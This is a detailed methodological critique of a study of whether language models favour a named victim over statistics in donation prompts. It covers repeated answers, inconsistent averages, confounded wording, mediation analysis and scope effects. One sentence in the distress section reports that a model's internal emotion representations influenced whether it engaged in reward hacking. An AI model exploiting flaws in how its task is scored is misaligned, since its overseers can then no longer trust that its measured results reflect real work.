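A simpler explanation for those reversals is that each rests on very few distinct answers. At temperature 0.7, 13 of the models answered each appeal about 50 times. An average of 50 whole-dollar gifts can be any multiple of two cents, yet all 26 averages in the appendix are multiples of 20 cents. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the 50 answers were drawn separately, but it would be expected if five answers each appeared ten times. The published values of d also fit that pattern. The published d of −1.565 for GPT-5.2, for example, matches 50 gifts of $3 to a named child and ten repeats of $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5 in response to the statistics.

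Software may have saved the first reply to each prompt and reused it for the other nine runs. The models might instead have given the same answer ten times in a row, but a model that consistent at temperature 0.7 should normally give the same answer at temperature 0, and several did not. Either way, ten copies of an answer provide little more information than one. With five independent answers per appeal, GPT-5.2's one-dollar reversal has a p-value of about 0.06, compared with "less than 0.001" in the main table. Bose, whose dataset has 41,904 rows, warns against treating such rows as independent samples. Raiyan makes the same point about repeated runs, but the p-values for individual models are still calculated from every run.

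A separate problem is that the headline averages, $4.06 and $3.79, conflict with the appendix. Raiyan attributes them to all 3,726 answers in Experiment 1, but the appendix puts the average of those answers at about $3.46, and an overall average cannot be lower than the averages of both its parts. The effect size does follow from the reported figures. The standard deviations of $1.28 and $1.16 pool to $1.22, and the 27-cent difference divided by $1.22 is 0.22.

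The headline figures probably describe only about half of the 3,726 answers. Combining the appendix figures for the two temperatures gives about $3.55 for the named child and $3.38 for the statistics, a gap of 17 cents and a d of about 0.13, compared with the headline d of 0.223. The published p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶ also suggests a smaller sample, because a d of 0.223 gives that value with about 1,820 answers but roughly 10⁻¹¹ with all 3,726. The appendix tables that list each model separately contain 1,823 answers.

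It is also reasonable to count each model once, which gives an average d of 0.37 across the 16 published values, with zero for the two models that always gave $5. The values vary so much that the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.79. Experiment 1 therefore supports a d of 0.13, 0.22 or 0.37, depending on which answers count and how much weight each model gets. It is good evidence that some models favour the named child under these prompts, but it is much less certain whether another model would.

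### Three ways of describing the bias

In Experiment 3, the model reads about the identifiable victim effect before it donates. The first two versions of the prompt are based on the two warnings Small and colleagues used. The third describes the preference for identifiable victims as irrational and asks the model to direct resources "where they can do the most good".

The gap remained in all three versions (d = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27). Across 5,685 answers, the named child received about $3.15 and the statistical victims $2.82. The size of the gap did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.66), although the third version raised gifts overall.

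Raiyan concludes that the effect does not depend on how the prompt frames the decision. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the gap in the models' giving persists under three descriptions of the bias. Every version of the prompt included one of these descriptions, so we can't tell whether any of them made the gap smaller than it would be under a neutral prompt. People who read either of the first two descriptions gave about the same to both kinds of victim.

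A model could also follow the third instruction and still prefer Rokia. Her appeal says a gift will help provide food, schooling and basic medical care, while the famine appeal doesn't say what a donation would do. A reader with only these two texts therefore has some reason to think the next dollar would be better used on Rokia.

### Which details raise giving

Experiment 9 avoids much of this difficulty by using one sick child in every version and adding details in six steps. The description starts with no personal details, then adds the child's age, sex, name and home city in turn, and ends with a full story. In that story, Rokia has large brown eyes and two small braids, used to help her mother carry water from the village well, and weighs only 28 pounds.

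Adding the age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding the sex, name and city then lowered it to $3.27, and adding the full story raised it to $3.62. A straight line through the six levels of detail explains 0.02% of the variation in the 6,148 answers, so the average gift did not generally rise with more detail.

The child's name was one of the details that lowered giving, which counts against the idea that models respond to identity itself. Raiyan proposes "demographic detail fatigue", in which a few bare facts make the child seem like a data point and only a story makes her seem like a person again. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. The story also adds the child's weight, which indicates how ill she is, so its effect might come from the severity of her illness.

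The increase for age is also uncertain, because the paper describes the starting point as "a person in need" in the main text and "a child" in the appendix. If the main text is right, the second step changes the victim from an unspecified person to a seven-year-old child, and the 38-cent increase may have little to do with identification. Raiyan acknowledges that age and sex can make a victim seem more vulnerable, but that caveat does not cover this change.

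The models' gifts rose by 35 cents between the fifth description and the full story. The models seem more responsive to such details than the human donors in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, whose feelings changed but whose gifts did not.

### Near and far victims

The largest effects come from Experiment 10, which compares a named seven-year-old with regional statistics in three places. Emily lives in Appalachia in the United States, Katya in Moldova and Rokia in Mali. Raiyan calls these places near, middle and far, which assumes an American audience. The models gave an average of $4.08 to Emily and $2.88 in response to the Appalachian statistics (d = 1.26). For Moldova, d was 1.14. The models gave $3.80 to Rokia and $2.80 in response to the statistics for her region (d = 0.99).

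A small standard deviation can't explain these gaps of a dollar or more. The appeals themselves are a more likely cause. Both prompts ask for money towards "the medical treatment described below", but only the stories describe treatment that a donation could buy. Each girl is in a hospital or clinic, her family cannot pay, and her life is in danger. The statistical texts only give figures for poverty and untreated illness. A model might give less for that reason alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of giving the donor something definite to fund.

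Distance mattered much less. Emily received 28 cents more than Rokia (d = 0.30), and the statistical appeals differed by only eight cents. Raiyan attributes the difference largely to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to near victims and $2.76 to far ones. If every model has equal weight, that model contributes about 11 of the 28 cents, so other models must also have given Emily more. The girls' illnesses also do not match exactly. Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28, so the child who seems most malnourished received the least.

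### Why the effect varies so much within one study

The effect size (d) for a named victim is about 0.15 in some of Raiyan's experiments and above 1 in Experiment 10. It varies even when the comparison hardly changes. Experiments 2, 4 and 6 each include a condition with the famine appeals, the participant persona and no added warning or reasoning instruction, but the gaps between appeals in those conditions were 36, 16 and 17 cents. With about 1,000 independent answers per appeal, chance would rarely produce a difference of 20 cents. Either small changes elsewhere in the prompt have large effects, or the answers are far from independent.

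Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests how models divide money among requests for aid, including how much more they give when the need has structural causes than when the applicant caused it. When the prompt simply asked models to allocate by "funding priority", the typical gap between these two cases was $165. It rose to $280 when the prompt defined priority by who would benefit most, and to $381 when it defined priority by who was most deserving. The ranking of models was more stable than the dollar amounts, which suggests that the size of any single gap is specific to its prompt.

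The jump in Experiment 10 seems to come mainly from its materials. Experiment 8 made the same request for medical money, but its unidentified victims also needed a particular treatment, and the full story raised gifts to a single child by only 26 cents. Weak statistical appeals cannot fully explain the jump, because the named children in Experiment 10 also received more than those in Experiment 8. A fairer test would describe the same treatment, cost and chance of success in both texts and change only whether the patient is identified.

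### The comparison with people

In the abstract, Raiyan compares the models' pooled effect of 0.223 with the human average of 0.10 from Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis and calls the models' effect about twice as large. Raiyan then calls the same two numbers close in the discussion and comparable in the conclusion. If the full data give a d of 0.13, the difference from 0.10 is negligible. If the human effect is nearly zero after correcting for publication bias, as Maier, Wong and Feldman estimated, the ratio would change greatly with small changes in the human estimate.

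The two figures also measure different things. Lee and Feeley averaged experiments with many kinds of appeals, while Experiment 1 uses versions of one famous pair. In a human sample, the spread comes from differences between people. Much of the spread in Raiyan's pooled answers comes instead from differences between models, whose average gifts to the named child mostly range from about $3 to $5. A different set of models would change that spread, and therefore d, even if every model's preference stayed the same.

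Dollar amounts can be compared more directly with the original Rokia study, since both used the same $5 scale. People who had not been warned about the effect gave Rokia $2.83 and the statistical victims $1.17, a gap of $1.66. The models gave about $3.55 and $3.38, which is somewhat more than people gave the named child and nearly three times what they gave the statistical victims. This may be because models have no money to lose. Giving this much also leaves little room for a preference for the named child to show. With $3.38 going to the statistical victims, the gap could be at most $1.62, slightly less than the $1.66 Small and colleagues observed.

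Models are also unreliable guides to the size of human effects in other experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had ten models take part in reconstructions of 12 human studies, with four ways of setting up the simulated participants. On their scale of agreement on effect sizes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what unrelated effects would produce, the best of the 40 combinations of model and setup scored 0.29. *Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier replication of 154 experiments with GPT-4, reports that most effects were larger than in the original studies. Models could therefore plausibly exaggerate a human preference for named victims, but a single ratio between two uncertain averages is weak evidence that they do.

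### A related test with a different result

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a separate test in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, though they work at the same university in Dhaka as Raiyan. They were studying which side controls a negotiation, not the human effect. In each of 1,049 games, one model held $100 and another tried to raise money from it over up to ten turns each. The second model spoke either for one identifiable person in need or for a group in a humanitarian crisis.

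The appeals for one person raised 19.8% of the money and those for a group raised 22.0% (d = −0.07). A further test ruled out effects larger than 0.2 in either direction among these 15 models, which include several that Raiyan also tested. Technical failures may explain part of the small advantage for groups. They ended play on the first turn in 35 of the games about one person, and Sadab and colleagues counted these games as raising no money. Leaving them out would raise the figure for one person to about 21%.

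The contrast between the appeals was weaker than in the Rokia experiments. Models speaking for a group still named an individual in 44% of their messages, compared with 80% for models speaking for one person, and they described a group in crisis instead of listing statistics. The model with the money was also told to keep as much as it could, and it gave nothing in 47% of games. Many of these games hid preferences because a model that refuses both kinds of appeal doesn't reveal which it favors. Raiyan's scale often had the same problem at the top, where models always gave $5.

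## How chat training, reasoning and warnings change the preference for a named victim

Raiyan attributes much of the models' preference for a named child to the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. This training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that human raters score highly. Raters may like a warm reply to a sad story, so the model may learn to respond strongly to such stories. Raiyan calls this the "Alignment Vulnerability Hypothesis" and describes the increase in the preference after chat training as the most robust pattern in all ten experiments.

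### Before and after chat training

The direct evidence comes from two of Meta's base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the larger pair, LLaMA 3 70B, the effect size (d) in the basic comparison was 0.47 for the base model and 1.38 for the tuned one, but the gap in dollars was similar, at 86 and 99 cents. The tuned model's d was about three times as large mainly because its answers varied much less, with an implied standard deviation of $0.72 against $1.83. If its answers had varied as much as the base model's, its 99-cent gap would have given a d of 0.54.

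Even the 13-cent difference may come from the temperature setting. The appendix gives separate averages for the 70B base model only at temperature 0.7, where the base model's gap was 75 cents and the tuned model's was 80 cents. The tuned model's overall gap is larger because its gap at temperature 0 was $1.60.

The tuned model gave the named child $1.89 more than the base model did and the statistical victims $1.76 more, so the gap between them grew by only $0.13. But the tuned model gave the named child the full $5 every time. The gap might have been larger without that limit, so the comparison doesn't rule out that tuning greatly amplifies the preference for a named victim.

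The base model's preference is also uncertain. Its averages and d at temperature 0.7 match what it would produce if it gave four different answers to each appeal, ten times each. Those answers would range from nothing to $5, and a 75-cent gap between two such groups of four could easily arise by chance.

The smaller pair, LLaMA 3 8B, provides almost no evidence about chat training. The tuned version gave $5 to everybody. The base version often failed to follow the required format, and its few usable answers averaged $1.40 for the named child and $3.00 for the statistical victims (p = 0.12). In the appendix's temperature 0 results, it instead gave more to the named child ($3.75 versus $3.00). Raiyan warns against treating these answers as a preference, but later lists the pair as evidence for the hypothesis. The same list includes the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, but these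 models differ in size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of chat training.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. This resembles the pattern Raiyan hypothesized, but it doesn't show whether the tuning created the biases or brought out something the base models had already learned.

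Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these possibilities by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and scored every result on 32 biases. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Tuning also changed the biases, but the direction depended on the model. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the original tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Some scores also went from near zero to much higher when only the random seed changed.

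Comparing the base and chat versions of one model, such as LLaMA 3 70B, therefore can't establish what chat training does in general. If the pattern for these 32 biases also holds for victims, much of the preference would come from the original training text, in which charities often tell one child's story to raise money. Nobody has yet swapped instruction data to test this for named victims. Raiyan calls the base comparison "suggestive" in a footnote, and the evidence supports that wording better than the paper's conclusion that RLHF "systematically amplifies" the bias.

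### Asking a model to reason

Small and colleagues concluded from their arithmetic experiment that deliberate thought suppresses sympathy in people. If so, written reasoning might weaken a model's preference for the named child. Raiyan tested this in Experiment 6 by presenting the two appeals with one of three reasoning instructions or with none.

The standard step-by-step instruction was to think about the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars. The empathetic version focused on the victims' feelings, daily life and suffering. The cost-effectiveness version, which Raiyan calls utilitarian, focused on lives saved per dollar and how to maximise total welfare.

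| Reasoning instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Standard step-by-step prompting more than doubled the gap, nearly all because gifts to the named child grew. The averages match the appendix, unlike the headline averages in Experiment 1, and the spread of answers is similar with and without the instruction, so the higher d reflects a real difference in dollars. But the 25-cent increase is not much larger than the variation between experiments, which Raiyan doesn't explain. The gap without any reasoning instruction was 17 cents here and 36 cents in Experiment 2.

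Cost-effectiveness reasoning removed the gap in donations between the named child and the statistical victims, without the "calculated callousness" that Raiyan had predicted. Compared with no reasoning instruction, the named child received 15 cents more and the statistical victims received 40 cents more.

Raiyan explains the effect of standard prompting as "autoregressive emotional scaffolding". Each token a model writes depends on the text before it. If its first sentence of reasoning dwells on Rokia's hunger, the next is likely to do the same, and by the time the model chooses a donation, it has already written a case for a large one. Raiyan did not analyse the reasoning texts and says the explanation still needs to be verified.

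Most models may not have written any such case first, because the format required by the prompts still put the donation before the explanation. If a model followed that format and did no hidden reasoning beforehand, the instruction's wording itself must have changed its answer.

The wording of these instructions could explain the results. The standard instruction draws attention to the impact of a donation, which Rokia's appeal describes and the famine appeal doesn't. The cost-effectiveness instruction draws attention to the number of lives saved, which may favour an appeal about millions. The empathetic instruction is about "victims" in general, and it raised donations to both appeals. If this explanation is right, the topics in the instruction matter and the reasoning may not. Raiyan could have tested this by asking models only to think step by step, and by listing the same topics without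 asking for steps, but did neither.

Each instruction also had only one wording. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A different wording of the standard instruction might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

The pooled figures also average over models that responded in opposite ways. With the standard instruction, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the statistical victims (d = −1.10), Granite showed no difference, and LLaMA 3 70B Instruct favoured the named victim (d = 6.37). LLaMA's d is so large because the model gave the named child $5 almost every time, which made the standard deviation used to calculate d very small.

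### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models think before they answer without being told to. Raiyan reports that such models, mainly GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, "invert the effect" by giving more to statistical victims than to a named one. Developers train these models largely on problems with checkable answers, which might teach them to question a first impression. A model that is only told to think step by step may instead write a longer defence of the answer it would have given anyway.

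DeepSeek's models offer the best comparison, because the company built R1 and the general-purpose V3 from the same base model. In Experiment 1, V3 gave the named child $4.32 and the statistical victims $3.61, while R1 gave $2.80 and $3.10. R1 gave less to both, but the drop was about three times as large for the named child. Of the results here, this is the closest to the pattern that Small and colleagues reported in people who thought deliberately.

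R1's preference for the statistical victims is weak, however. At temperature 0 it gave $2.80 to both appeals. The preference appeared only at 0.7, where it gave an average of $3.20 to the statistical victims and $2.80 to the named one. These averages are again consistent with five answers repeated ten times each, and a 40-cent gap between two groups of five could easily arise by chance. GPT-5.2 also favoured the statistical victims only at the higher temperature.

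Other models that reason before answering, including GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, gave the named child between 40 cents and $1.60 more. Raiyan lists only R1 as a reasoning model and puts GPT-5.2 in the same "flagship" category as Gemini and Grok. The claim that reasoning models reverse the effect therefore depends on counting the two that did and leaving out several that didn't.

A small test of a related bias also found no sign that a reasoning model is less partial to victims. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked models to rate the moral character of a student whose classmate either returned her iPad or broke it. Being a victim raised the student's rating by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale with ChatGPT 5 Thinking and by 0.9 with ChatGPT 5 Instant, compared with about 0.5 among people. Liu ran each version only ten times. The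 Instant model also rated the student at 7.9 when nothing had happened to her, so its rating could rise by at most 1.1 points.

### Warnings and warm-up tasks

In Experiment 2, half of the prompts included the warning that Small and colleagues had given their participants, including its Baby Jessica example. The models' average gift to the named child stayed at about $2.98 with the warning, while their average gift to the statistical victims fell from about $2.63 to $2.45. The gap therefore grew from 36 to 54 cents.

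The warning widened the model's gap but nearly closed the gap in people, who gave less to Rokia and about the same to the statistical victims. Raiyan describes the model's result as a close replication of the human one, but the two share only a drop in total giving. A model that was simply reproducing the published study would have cut its gifts to Rokia.

Raiyan also reports that 94.5% of models correctly identified and defined the effect, and calls their failure to correct for it a "bias blind spot". The percentage must refer to answers, since no whole number of models out of 16 comes to 94.5%. Raiyan's question gave the models the effect's name and asked whether they were aware of it, then whether that awareness had influenced the donation. Saying yes to the first part takes much less knowledge than defining the effect unaided.

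The warning stated that people react strongly to specific victims and that statistics seldom evoke such reactions, but it didn't tell models to correct for this. The models had already read an instruction to answer "as a person would", as they did in every experiment after the first. A model that followed this instruction and used the information in the warning would give less to the statistical victims, because the warning implied that a person would. The result is what one would expect from a model predicting human behaviour, so it doesn't reveal a failure of self-control.

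The 18-cent fall is small, and chance could explain it if the answers in Experiment 2 contain as many repeats as those in Experiment 1 appear to. Raiyan singles out GPT-OSS-20B as a possible case of real correction because, after the warning, it gave less to the named child (d = −0.59) but no less to the statistical victims. With 16 models, one such exception could easily be luck.

Experiment 5 gave the same models slightly altered versions of both warm-up tasks from the human study. Some prompts began with the arithmetic, and others began by asking for one-word feelings about things like a sunset or holding a newborn kitten. The models gave the named child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the feelings task, while their gifts to the statistical victims differed by only about ten cents between the two tasks. The named child received roughly 8 cents more than the statistical victims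 after the arithmetic and 50 cents more after the feelings task.

The direction matches the human result, though in the human study Rokia's gifts differed by $1.15 between the tasks. Raiyan interprets the models' result through the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and emotional, the other slow and analytical. A simpler explanation is that the model processes the task and the appeal as one text. The feelings task included an instruction to base answers "to the following questions" on the feelings experienced, and the donation question followed soon after, so the models may have applied the instruction to that question too.

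Like the human study, the experiment had no version without a warm-up task, so it can't show whether arithmetic reduced the preference or talk of kittens increased it.

Raiyan's summary table ranks interventions by how much they reduce the effect, but not all of its rows use suitable comparisons. For the arithmetic task, it lists a cut from 0.51 to 0.08, or 84%, but the 0.51 depends on the feelings task and is not a neutral baseline. For the warning, it lists a fall from 0.35 to 0.19, but these are different quantities because the 0.19 is the size of the drop in gifts to the statistical victims. The gap actually grew by half. The rows for empathetic and cost-effectiveness reasoning are comparable because both use the same baseline, a prompt without a reasoning instruction. The table omits standard step-by-step prompting, which increased the gap more than either of the other reasoning instructions.

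### Does distress explain the preference?

Kogut and Ritov proposed that a single identified victim attracts more help because people find the case distressing. Raiyan looked for the same mechanism in Experiment 8, where models chose a donation and then rated their distress and empathic concern on scales from 1 to 7. The distress questions covered feeling worried, upset, sad, disturbed and troubled, and the empathic concern questions covered feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards the victims.

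Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. The part that passes through distress is a × b, where a is the amount by which identifying a victim raises reported distress, and b is the amount by which donations rise with each extra point of distress, with identification held constant. Raiyan's figures fit an a of about 0.17 points and a b of about 0.66, which gives 0.11. The total effect of identification was 0.41, so distress accounts for about 27% of it. Empathic concern accounts for another 6%, and about two thirds passes through neither.

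The mediation analysis treats the ratings as causes of the donation, but the required format had models state the donation first. A model that has just written "$5" may report high distress because that fits a large gift. The analysis can't distinguish this from distress causing the donation, since both would produce the same correlation. Differences between models could also contribute, since a model that tends to give the maximum may also tend to choose high ratings, whoever the victim is.

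A full description raised gifts by 46 cents for a group of eight but only 26 cents for a single child, which fits the distress explanation badly. In the same experiment, the path through distress was stronger for the single victim than for the group, which Raiyan takes as agreement with the human mechanism. If distress drove the preference, one would expect the single child to get the larger increase.

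It is also doubtful that the ratings measure anything that existed before the questions. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes over 100 conversations per model. The probes estimate the same states from a model's internal activity. Even where a rating was significantly and positively associated with its probe, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating on average. A reading taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply.

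The ratings were also not specific, since a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the probe for some other state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. If ratings of distress and empathic concern overlap in the same way, the split between 27% and 6% means little. Martorell and Bianchi did not test distress, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the frontier models in Raiyan's study may differ. They also found that directly changing the internal state changed the rating in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings depend at least partly on that state.

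A state may also affect behaviour without appearing in the ratings. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an artificially induced pain state changed a model's behaviour, but the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched controls, even when asked while the state was present. Low distress ratings would therefore be no more reliable than high ones as evidence about whether an emotional mechanism is involved.

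Researchers can examine a model's internal states directly instead of relying on its self-reports. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identified internal representations of emotions such as fear, distress and calm. According to Raiyan's summary, these representations influenced what the model did next, including whether it engaged in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Something like distress might therefore affect a model's donations, but Anthropic did not test the identifiable victim effect.

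Raiyan suggests checking whether a named child's story activates such representations more strongly than famine statistics do. That would show only a correlation, since a sad story may activate a representation of distress that doesn't affect the donation. A stronger test would be to suppress the representation while the model reads each appeal and check whether the gap in giving shrinks. Both appeals would describe the need and the use of the money identically.

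## Giving as the number of victims rises from one to three million

The comparison between Rokia and the famine statistics changes both whether a victim is identified and how many victims there are. In Experiment 7, Raiyan varied the number of victims. The models read that 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children in Mali faced severe hunger, and then chose a gift of up to $5. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, which is 28% less.

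Scope insensitivity alone would have left the average level. This fall is a stronger result, a case of compassion fade.

### How steeply gifts fell

Each number appeared in two versions, a plain one that only stated how many children were hungry and one that added what Raiyan calls a brief narrative context. The published example of that context, that 100,000 children are "enough to fill a large football stadium", is a size comparison rather than a story. The 16 models gave 2,492 answers to the 12 prompts, or about 13 per model for each prompt.

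Three million is about six and a half tenfold steps above one (log₁₀ 3,000,000 = 6.48). The average gift therefore fell by $0.91 / 6.48, or about 14 cents, for each tenfold increase in victims. As a formula,

gift ≈ $3.29 − $0.14 × log₁₀ N.

On this line, a second victim would lower the gift by only 4 cents, or about 1%. But the Swedish students in the experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues gave 6% to 30% less to two children than to one. Raiyan did not test two victims, so the actual drop in the models' gifts may be larger.

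The logarithmic line explains 6% of the variation in the answers (R² = 0.06), and a straight line in N explains 2%. Raiyan takes the difference as confirmation of a numbed, "concave" response. But the straight line was unlikely to fit well, because the first five numbers all lie in the bottom 4% of the range from one to three million, so it does little more than compare three million with everything else. The word "concave" is also wrong, because it describes a response that rises by smaller and smaller steps, like the power curve for brightness. The models' gifts fell as N rose, quickly at first and then more slowly.

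The published fits also imply a smaller drop in giving than the two averages do. The standard deviation of all the answers together is about $1.00. If there were about as many answers for each number of victims, an R² of 0.06 corresponds to a drop of about 11 cents per tenfold increase in victims, or 70 cents over the whole range. The straight-line fit implies an average of about $2.55 for three million victims instead of $2.38. The $2.38 may come from the plain version alone, since Raiyan reports that the size comparisons raised gifts at 100,000 and at three million victims.

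Even the smaller fall, of 70 cents, is probably real. In Experiment 1, the ten runs at temperature 0.7 look like copies of a single answer. If the same happened here, each model gave only one independent answer per prompt, which leaves 32 answers for one victim and 32 for three million. The fall would still be about three standard errors.

It is less clear how far this holds for individual models. LLaMA 3 70B had an R² of 0.33, which Raiyan describes as steep numbing, while IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B had an R² of zero. But R² measures how closely the answers follow the line, not how steep it is. A model that always gave $3 for the small numbers and $2 for the large ones would have a higher R² than one whose gifts fell from $5 to $1 with a lot of scatter. Granite's answers may have been level only because of the $5 limit, since it gave $5 almost every time in Experiment 1. Qwen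 gave the famine victims $3.40 in that experiment, well below the limit, so its level response is better evidence that the number made no difference.

Raiyan also argues that the curve is stable across temperatures, citing an overall average gift of $2.84 at temperature 0 and $2.87 at 0.7. But similar averages don't show that the slopes are similar, since a falling curve and a rising one can have the same average. Several models did reverse their preferences between these temperatures in Experiment 1.

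### A name at one end of the scale

The plain prompt for a single victim reads "A child named Amara, aged 6, in Mali is facing severe hunger". In the published prompt for 100,000, the children have no names or ages. The first step, from one child to ten, therefore removes the name and age as well as adding nine children. In Experiment 9, adding an age raised the average gift by 38 cents, which is more than a third of the 91-cent fall. But Amara's details are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Raiyan reports that gifts declined by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in victims, and only the number changes after the first step.

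Raiyan's label of psychophysical numbing doesn't fit, because the prompts don't specify how many children a gift would save. A model that gave less as the crisis grew would show numbing if it assumed $5 would feed the same number of children every time, but it might instead have assumed that $5 would do less good in a larger crisis, which is a belief about charities.

As in every experiment after the first, the models were also answering "as a person would", so some of the fall in giving may reflect a prediction of how people would give, learned from published work on compassion fade. That prediction would be out of date, since people in the larger recent samples gave about the same to one victim as to many.

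### Should a gift grow with the need?

Västfjäll and colleagues begin their paper with the principle that, in a rational world, efforts to prevent harm would increase in proportion to the threat. This makes sense for a government, or for donors as a group, because feeding a million people costs far more than feeding ten. Raiyan's benchmark for a rational agent applies much the same principle to one small gift.

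*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software that decides who gets humanitarian aid first, cites a United Nations plan for 2026 that requests $23 billion to help 87 million people, or about $264 per person for the year. At that price, $5 pays for roughly a week of one person's aid, whether one person or a million are in need. A donor who would give $5 when one person is in need therefore has the same reason to give it when a million are, but no new reason to give more.

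The argument can be put in symbols. Suppose each dollar buys h units of help, the donor values each unit at w, and giving away g dollars costs the donor c(g) in other things they could have bought. The donor should choose the g that makes

w × h × g − c(g)

as large as possible. The number of victims, N, does not appear. It can matter by changing h, or by being so small that the donor runs out of people to help. If K is the cost of meeting one person's need, and G is what the donor would give to a need without limit, the best gift is whichever is smaller, G or K × N.

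The table shows this calculation for a donor with G = $4, first when aid costs $264 per person and then when a medicine costs $2 per person. The last column shows the line through Raiyan's two averages.

| People in need | Best gift if aid costs $264 each | Best gift if aid costs $2 each | Models' line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $3.29 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.25 |
| 10 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.15 |
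| 1,000,000 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.45 |

With the cheap medicine, $2 meets a single victim's need in full, so the gift should double when a second victim appears and stay level after that. With ordinary humanitarian aid, $4 doesn't cover even one person, so the gift should be the same for any number of victims. A gift that falls, or that keeps rising up to three million victims, fits neither case.

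A donor could still have reasons to respond to the size of a crisis, because h may depend on N. A charity that helps the worst-off first may find more desperate cases in a larger famine, so the next dollar does more good. It may do less if the roads are jammed or other donors have already responded to the news. Raiyan's prompts provide no evidence for either effect. The stated destination for donations is the food crisis "in Southern Africa and Ethiopia" at every number of victims, even though the money is meant to help children in Mali.

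One of the main alternatives to emotional numbing as an explanation is that donors expect their money to make less difference when there are more victims. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that donors then give less because they expect less regret if they keep the money. Their evidence is mixed. In a hypothetical appeal for one or five children, the number did not detectably change how much good people thought a donation would do. In a second experiment with real money, statistics about the wider crisis slightly lowered the perceived impact, and people who saw less impact gave less, but the statistics had no clear overall effect on donations. Raiyan's rating questions did not cover how much good the gift would do, so we can't tell from the models' answers a change in reported feeling from a change in expected impact.

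The fixed-budget argument shows that giving the same amount regardless of the number of victims can be sensible, but not that anyone does so for that reason. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on why people neglect quantity. The results generally did not fit explanations based on limited budgets or the warm glow of taking part. People seemed to respond to the type of good and overlook how much of it was on offer. A model might similarly give $3 for ten hungry children and for ten thousand because it responds to the words "hungry children" and ignores the number. Its gifts would look the same as those of a model that had reasoned about how much good the next dollar would do.

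### One child or eight

Experiment 8 compared one sick child with a group of eight, at four levels of detail: no details, ages only, ages and names, and full stories. Raiyan collected 8,275 answers. With no details, the models gave an average of $3.33 to the single child and $3.13 to the group. With full stories, they gave $3.598 to the child and $3.594 to the group.

Identification therefore raised gifts to the group (d = 0.38) at least as much as gifts to the individual (d = 0.25). By contrast, when people show the singularity effect, identification raises gifts only to a single victim. The larger gain for the group may be partly due to the texts. The group's full story describes eight children in turn and is more than twice as long as Rokia's, so it contains more details that might move a reader, such as Moussa's wide smile and Aissatou's faded yellow dress.

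The figures without details help interpret Experiment 7. Here the single child has no name or age, so Amara's problem doesn't arise, and the group still received 20 cents less than the child. The line from Experiment 7 predicts a drop of about 13 cents between one victim and eight. The two experiments therefore agree reasonably well that a larger number of victims lowers the gift a little, even when nobody has a name.

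Raiyan calls the equal gifts with full stories "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that a rich enough story overrides the models' sensitivity to number. But that sensitivity would mean giving more to more children, and without the stories the models gave less to eight children than to one. If anything, the stories removed a small bias against the group.

Whether equal gifts to one child and to eight show scope neglect depends on whether treating eight costs more. In Kogut and Ritov's appeal, the same sum saved either one child or all eight, but the prompts in Experiment 8 give no cost, only a warning that the children may die "unless adequate funding is raised soon". Giving more to the group makes sense if $1,000 would treat all the children, but not if treatment costs $1,000 per child, because $5 then pays for half a percent of one child's treatment in either case. Without a stated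 cost, the more natural assumption is probably that treating eight children costs more than treating one.

The $5 limit would have hidden a strong preference for the group, and models that always give $5 bring the two averages closer together. If five of the 16 models did this, the other 11 would have averaged about $2.95, and only their answers could have shown a preference for the larger number of victims.

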